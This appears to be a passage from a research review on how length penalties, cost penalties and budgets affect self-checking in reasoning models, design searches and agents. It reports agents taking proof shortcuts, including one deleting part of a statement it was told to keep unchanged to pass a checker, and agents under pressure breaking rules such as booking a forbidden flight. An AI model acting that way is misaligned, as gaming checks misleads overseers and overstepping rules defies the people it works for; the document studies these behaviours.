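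For the AFlow search that Shao and colleagues ran, this would mean adding requests for malicious code to HumanEval and giving points for refusing them. Designs with a selection step that discards these refusals would then lose points. The search could also select a scaffold that refuses harmless requests, so the ordinary programming tasks would have to keep enough weight. The developer would need to test the final design on other kinds of requests, because a search can learn to handle only the kinds it has seen. Lee and colleagues' results support such testing, since their agent's pass rate could rise while its score on data outside the search fell.

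## What length penalties and tight budgets do to checking

None of the design-search papers in the earlier sections reports how many verifiers remain with and without a cost penalty. Two related lines of research provide closer evidence because they penalize or limit resource use in settings where researchers can count the checks. In the first, developers train a reasoning model with a length penalty, which lowers the reward as the chain of thought gets longer, and measure how often the model still checks its work. In the second, researchers record what an agent does under a limit on money or time.

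Both settings differ from a search over scaffolds. A length penalty changes the model's weights, so it affects the model's behavior in every scaffold. A check inside a chain of thought is also smaller than a verifier, sometimes a single sentence. Training can gradually make such checks rarer, while a design search mostly keeps or drops a whole step. An agent on a budget decides during a run what to skip, with no selection among designs, and a check carries no penalty until money or time runs short.

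### Redundant and useful checks

Losing checks matters only if some of them would have caught a mistake. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often checks do. They gave problems from four mathematics benchmarks to four reasoning models and had GPT-5 label the steps in which a model commented on its own reasoning. A step is a *rethink* if the model changes its approach and a *recheck* if it verifies a result it already has. About 85% to 95% of the rechecks were *confirmatory*, meaning that they found no error, and the rest were *corrective*. The models also reflected most on the easiest of the four benchmarks, so they weren't limiting their checks to the problems that needed them.

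A confirmatory check isn't necessarily redundant, because the model couldn't predict the outcome with certainty and, at these rates, between one recheck in twenty and one in seven corrects something. When assessing cost, it makes more sense to call a check redundant if one could have predicted that it would find nothing.

Long and colleagues tested whether unnecessary rechecks can be predicted. They stored past rechecks with their outcomes. When the model begins a new recheck, a program looks up similar ones and, if those rarely found an error, inserts a short instruction to move on. This cut token use by up to 20.3% with about the same accuracy, so a fair number of rechecks are predictably unnecessary.

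A length penalty involves no such prediction. Suppose ten of a model's 100 rechecks correct an error. Deleting 30 rechecks at random would lose three corrections on average, while deleting the 30 with the poorest record might lose none. *APR* (2026) makes this criticism of penalties on total length, which don't distinguish redundant passages from necessary ones and so may remove both.

### Shares and frequencies

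In *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) give a correct answer 1 point, plus 0.5 if it is within a target length. A wrong answer gets −0.5. The program sets separate targets for easy, medium and hard questions and adjusts them during training. In one version, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average response on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition shrank from 15,956 tokens to 5,263, and its accuracy rose from 28.9% to 31.5%.

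Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, labeled the behaviors in the chains of thought over the course of this training. *Backtracking*, or revising an approach after finding an error or dead end, fell from over 30% of labeled behaviors to just above 10%, while the share of verification stayed stable.

Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *AALC*, applied the same categories to a different length reward and seem to have found a different result. All four behaviors they counted, including verification, became less frequent on MATH problems. By the 60th training step, one model had stopped writing the Python-style code it had been using to check answers to word problems.

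The two results are compatible because the first is about each behavior's share of the total, while the second is about how often the behavior occurs. Suppose a chain of thought contains 100 behaviors, of which 30 are backtracks and 20 are verifications. After training it contains 40, of which 4 are backtracks and 8 are verifications. Verification still makes up 20% of the behaviors, but the model verifies less than half as often. The responses that Liu and colleagues analyzed had shrunk by two thirds, so the number of verifications in them probably fell too, unless verifications were much denser in the shorter text. The studies also used different models and questions, and different language models to label the behaviors.

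The length reward may not have caused all of the decline in checking in AALC. Li and colleagues also trained each model on correctness alone, and for both of their main models this produced just over 60% of the shortening on MATH that they got with the length reward added. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers went from 578 tokens to 395 with the correctness reward alone and to 288 with both. The behavior counts cover only the models trained with the length reward, so some of the checks might have disappeared even without it. Both kinds of training also capped answers at about 1,000 tokens, which itself favors shorter answers.

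### Whether the lost checks had been useful

Accuracy is indirect evidence of whether the lost checks mattered. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 73.9% of the MATH problems after training with the length reward and 73.0% after training on correctness alone. The other main model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, solved 82.8% with the length reward and 82.9% without it. Most of the checks these models stopped making must therefore have been redundant, at least on these problems.

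The reward in AALC may preserve useful checks better than its formula suggests. The length term is worth at most a millionth of a point, while a correct answer is worth nearly a whole point. Such a small term can still affect training because the training method, GRPO, compares several answers to the same question and usually rescales the differences between their rewards. Correctness decides the comparison unless the answers are all right or all wrong, in which case they differ only in length. On MATH, where the models solve most problems, the pressure would then fall mainly on questions they answer reliably, where a recheck is least likely to find an error. When Li and colleagues made the length term ten times larger, accuracy fell from 73% to 71%, and the answers became only about 30 tokens shorter. The stronger pressure removed something useful, though the accuracy figures don't show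 whether it was checking.

The rise in accuracy that Liu and colleagues report is harder to interpret, because their training also rewarded correct answers, and gains from that reward could hide the loss of some useful checks. When they used a cruder method, cutting off every response at 8,192 tokens during training and counting the unfinished ones as wrong, accuracy on AIME fell from 28.9% to 24.8%. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, it fell to 19.2%. More than 75% of the AIME responses had originally been longer than 8,192 tokens, so the limit penalized reasoning that hard problems often need.

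Responses on AIME were similar in length under the crude limit of 8,192 tokens (about 4,500 tokens) and the gentler reward (about 5,300). Both also made words such as "wait" and "recheck" rarer, but only the crude limit lowered accuracy. The decline in these words is therefore weak evidence about whether useful checks were lost. The most likely explanation for the gentler reward's result is that the model mostly gave up redundant backtracking.

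Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) offer some support for this in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*. They sampled 20 responses per question from four models and counted words that suggest backtracking. On the mathematics benchmarks, correct responses from one 32-billion-parameter model contained an average of 95 such words, compared with 352 in incorrect ones. The other three models showed the same pattern. But a model that has difficulty with a question will backtrack more and fail more, and stopping it from backtracking wouldn't make it succeed. Harder questions also needed more reasoning, up to about three times as much as easy ones.

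The training experiment by Hassid and colleagues is better evidence. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on the shortest of ten sample solutions to each of 1,000 questions, and another copy on randomly chosen solutions. The first copy scored 57.9% on the mathematics benchmarks and the second 56.3%. Learning from short solutions evidently didn't stop the model from backtracking when it needed to. But the pressure to be brief was mild, since the first copy's reasoning was only 5.8% shorter.

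### Charging only for what follows the right answer

*Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) tries to aim the penalty at redundant checks. If the final answer is correct, the penalty is

(L − L_first)/L

where L is the length of the chain of thought and L_first is the length up to the first appearance of the correct answer. A wrong final answer gets no length penalty. If the model writes the right answer after 600 tokens and spends another 400 confirming it, the penalty is 0.4. If it first writes a wrong answer, then checks it and reaches the right one after 950 of 1,000 tokens, the penalty is only 0.05.

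The length penalty therefore barely affects self-correction, but it does discourage the habit of checking, because the model has to choose whether to check while its answer could still be right or wrong. Suppose a check takes up 40% of the chain and repairs half of all wrong answers, and a correct answer earns one point more than a wrong one. If the first answer has probability p of being right, checking lowers the average reward by 0.4p through the penalty and raises it by 0.5(1 − p) through repairs. Checking therefore increases the reward only when p is below about 56%. At 70%, a check would still raise accuracy by 15 percentage points, but the model would earn more by skipping it. The same trade-off determines whether a penalized search keeps a verifier, except that the model can choose separately for each answer.

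In one example from a mathematics competition, the original Qwen3-8B model made seven redundant checks after first getting the right answer. After training with this penalty, it made three (two, according to the example's caption). A second version, which had also learned to leave out the closing summary, stopped at the first correct answer.

One example can't show how the model behaves on other problems, so *Correct, Concise and Complete* also counts how often the correct answer appears in each chain of thought. The count fell on three mathematics benchmarks, but it is a rough measure of checking, as the paper acknowledges. A model could also lower the count by doing its checks before it first writes down the answer, where the penalty doesn't apply.

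The accuracy figures suggest that the penalty removed more than redundant checks on the hardest problems:

| Training of Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens | AIME 25 accuracy | AIME 25 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 4,837 | 68.5% | 17,402 |
| Correctness reward, limit of 16,000 tokens | 94.0% | 4,388 | 67.0% | 15,707 |
| Penalty after the first correct answer | 94.0% | 3,098 | 63.9% | 13,017 |
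| The same, without the closing summary | 93.8% | 2,403 | 62.4% | 11,965 |
| Hard limit, lowered from 8,000 to 4,000 tokens | 93.4% | 2,703 | 55.5% | 10,770 |
| Penalty relative to other answers' lengths | 92.2% | 1,734 | 50.2% | 7,475 |

On MATH-500, the model's responses became a third to a half shorter with no loss of accuracy, so the checks it dropped there were redundant. On AIME 25, even the targeted penalty lowered accuracy by 3 to 5 points compared with training that rewarded only correctness. The two blunter methods in the last rows lowered it by 11 to 17 points. Some of the missing text must have been useful, but it could have been checking, exploration of other approaches, or both.

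These results could affect a design search if the executor is a model that has learned to check itself less. Such a model may leave more errors for a separate verifier to fix, which would make the search more likely to keep the verifier despite a cost penalty.

### Agents with limited budgets

Checking can use more of an agent's budget than any other step. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 300 runs in which an agent looked for security flaws in open-source software. In an average run, the agent formed 32 hypotheses about flaws and started to check 24 of them. Verification took up 73.8% of the budget, measured in running time. Checking one hypothesis took 11.1 times as long as forming one.

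The agents abandoned 63% of the checks they began, but this doesn't by itself show that a tight budget cuts verification short. A check ends when the agent either confirms the flaw or abandons the hypothesis, so the 63% includes hypotheses that agents sensibly dropped early because they looked false. Zhang and colleagues also don't report these figures for a larger budget, so we can't tell whether agents with more time finish more checks.

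The study therefore shows that the agents checked selectively, but not how much of what they skipped would have been useful. A cost penalty in this setting would fall mostly on verification, but verification would still not be worth dropping. A flaw counts as found only when the agent demonstrates it, so an agent that stopped checking would score nothing.

In *SEVERUS*, Silva, Afonso and colleagues (2026) tested agents on restoring missing parts of mathematical proofs about computer programs. Each attempt ended once it had cost $5 or run for four hours. A verification program tested the proofs, and a second checker looked for shortcuts the first would accept, such as assuming a statement instead of proving it. The agents could run both as they worked.

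The second checker flagged shortcuts in 13% of the attempts by GPT-6 Sol and 24% of those by the cheaper GPT-6 Luna. Sol went on to solve 67 of its 72 flagged attempts and Luna 101 of its 138, replacing the shortcuts with real proofs. Some of the shortcuts may have been placeholders for the agent to fill in later. Others clearly broke the rules. In one case, Luna deleted half of a statement it was supposed to leave unchanged, then restored and proved it after the checker flagged the deletion.

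This is rule-breaking, most of it temporary, but Silva and colleagues didn't vary the budget to test whether it caused the behavior. Luna took shortcuts more often than Sol, even though its tokens cost about 18 times less and it never reached the $5 limit, which suggests that money wasn't the cause. The limits did affect whether agents finished. Of Sol's 107 failed attempts, 88 ran out of money, and 25 of Luna's 126 reached the four-hour limit.

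The agents also didn't check less when the work got longer and used more of the budget. At every difficulty level, they ran the verification program between one and two times per edit. The program uses few tokens, and an agent can't succeed without passing it, so skipping it would have gained them little.

### Pressure to break a rule

Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, tested whether pressure makes agents break rules. They adapted 1,000 tasks from three agent benchmarks and a set of medical scenarios, with low-pressure and high-pressure conditions. In the tasks, a strict rule conflicts with the user's goal. In one, the agent is not allowed to book flights, but the user has to be in Tokyo by 9:00 and the fastest train arrives five hours late. The right response is to refuse and explain why.

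*Safety adherence* is the average share of applicable rules that the agent follows at each step. *Goal success* is the share of tasks in which the agent reaches the goal, even by breaking a rule, or correctly refuses an impossible task. Under high pressure, GPT-4o's safety adherence fell from 0.711 to 0.545, while its goal success rose from 0.609 to 0.690. In the basic setup, adherence fell for all five models, but goal success rose for only two.

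Only some of the pressures in this study concern time or cost. Jiang and Tang distinguish three sources:

- *Resource scarcity* covers time limits, step budgets and shortages of money or computation. An agent with few steps left may have to choose between failing and skipping a safety check.
- *Environmental friction* covers failing tools, missing information and rules that don't fit the situation.
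- *Social inducement* covers users who plead, threaten or stress how urgent the task is, and tempting options that the agent has no permission to use.

The results aren't broken down by source, so nobody can tell how much of GPT-4o's decline came from scarce resources. Even the deadline in the Tokyo example differs from a latency penalty, because it concerns when the traveler arrives, and the agent wouldn't meet it by thinking faster or checking less. The agent looked through the train connections, found none that would work, and decided to book a flight as an exception, which it refused to do without the urgent wording.

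The study thus shows that agents break rules under a mixture of pressures, most of which a cost penalty doesn't create. It doesn't show that agents saved tokens by leaving out checks. One preliminary test suggests that a penalty on tokens or time might instead help agents follow rules, because it would favor shorter runs, and agents satisfied fewer constraints when Jiang and Tang extended the task beyond fifty steps.

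An additional check didn't reliably prevent the violations either. When GPT-4o had to criticize its own plan for possible violations before acting, its adherence under high pressure was 0.529, slightly lower than without the criticism. Separating the planner from urgent messages and tool errors raised adherence slightly, to 0.561, but this takes an extra model call to filter the planner's input.
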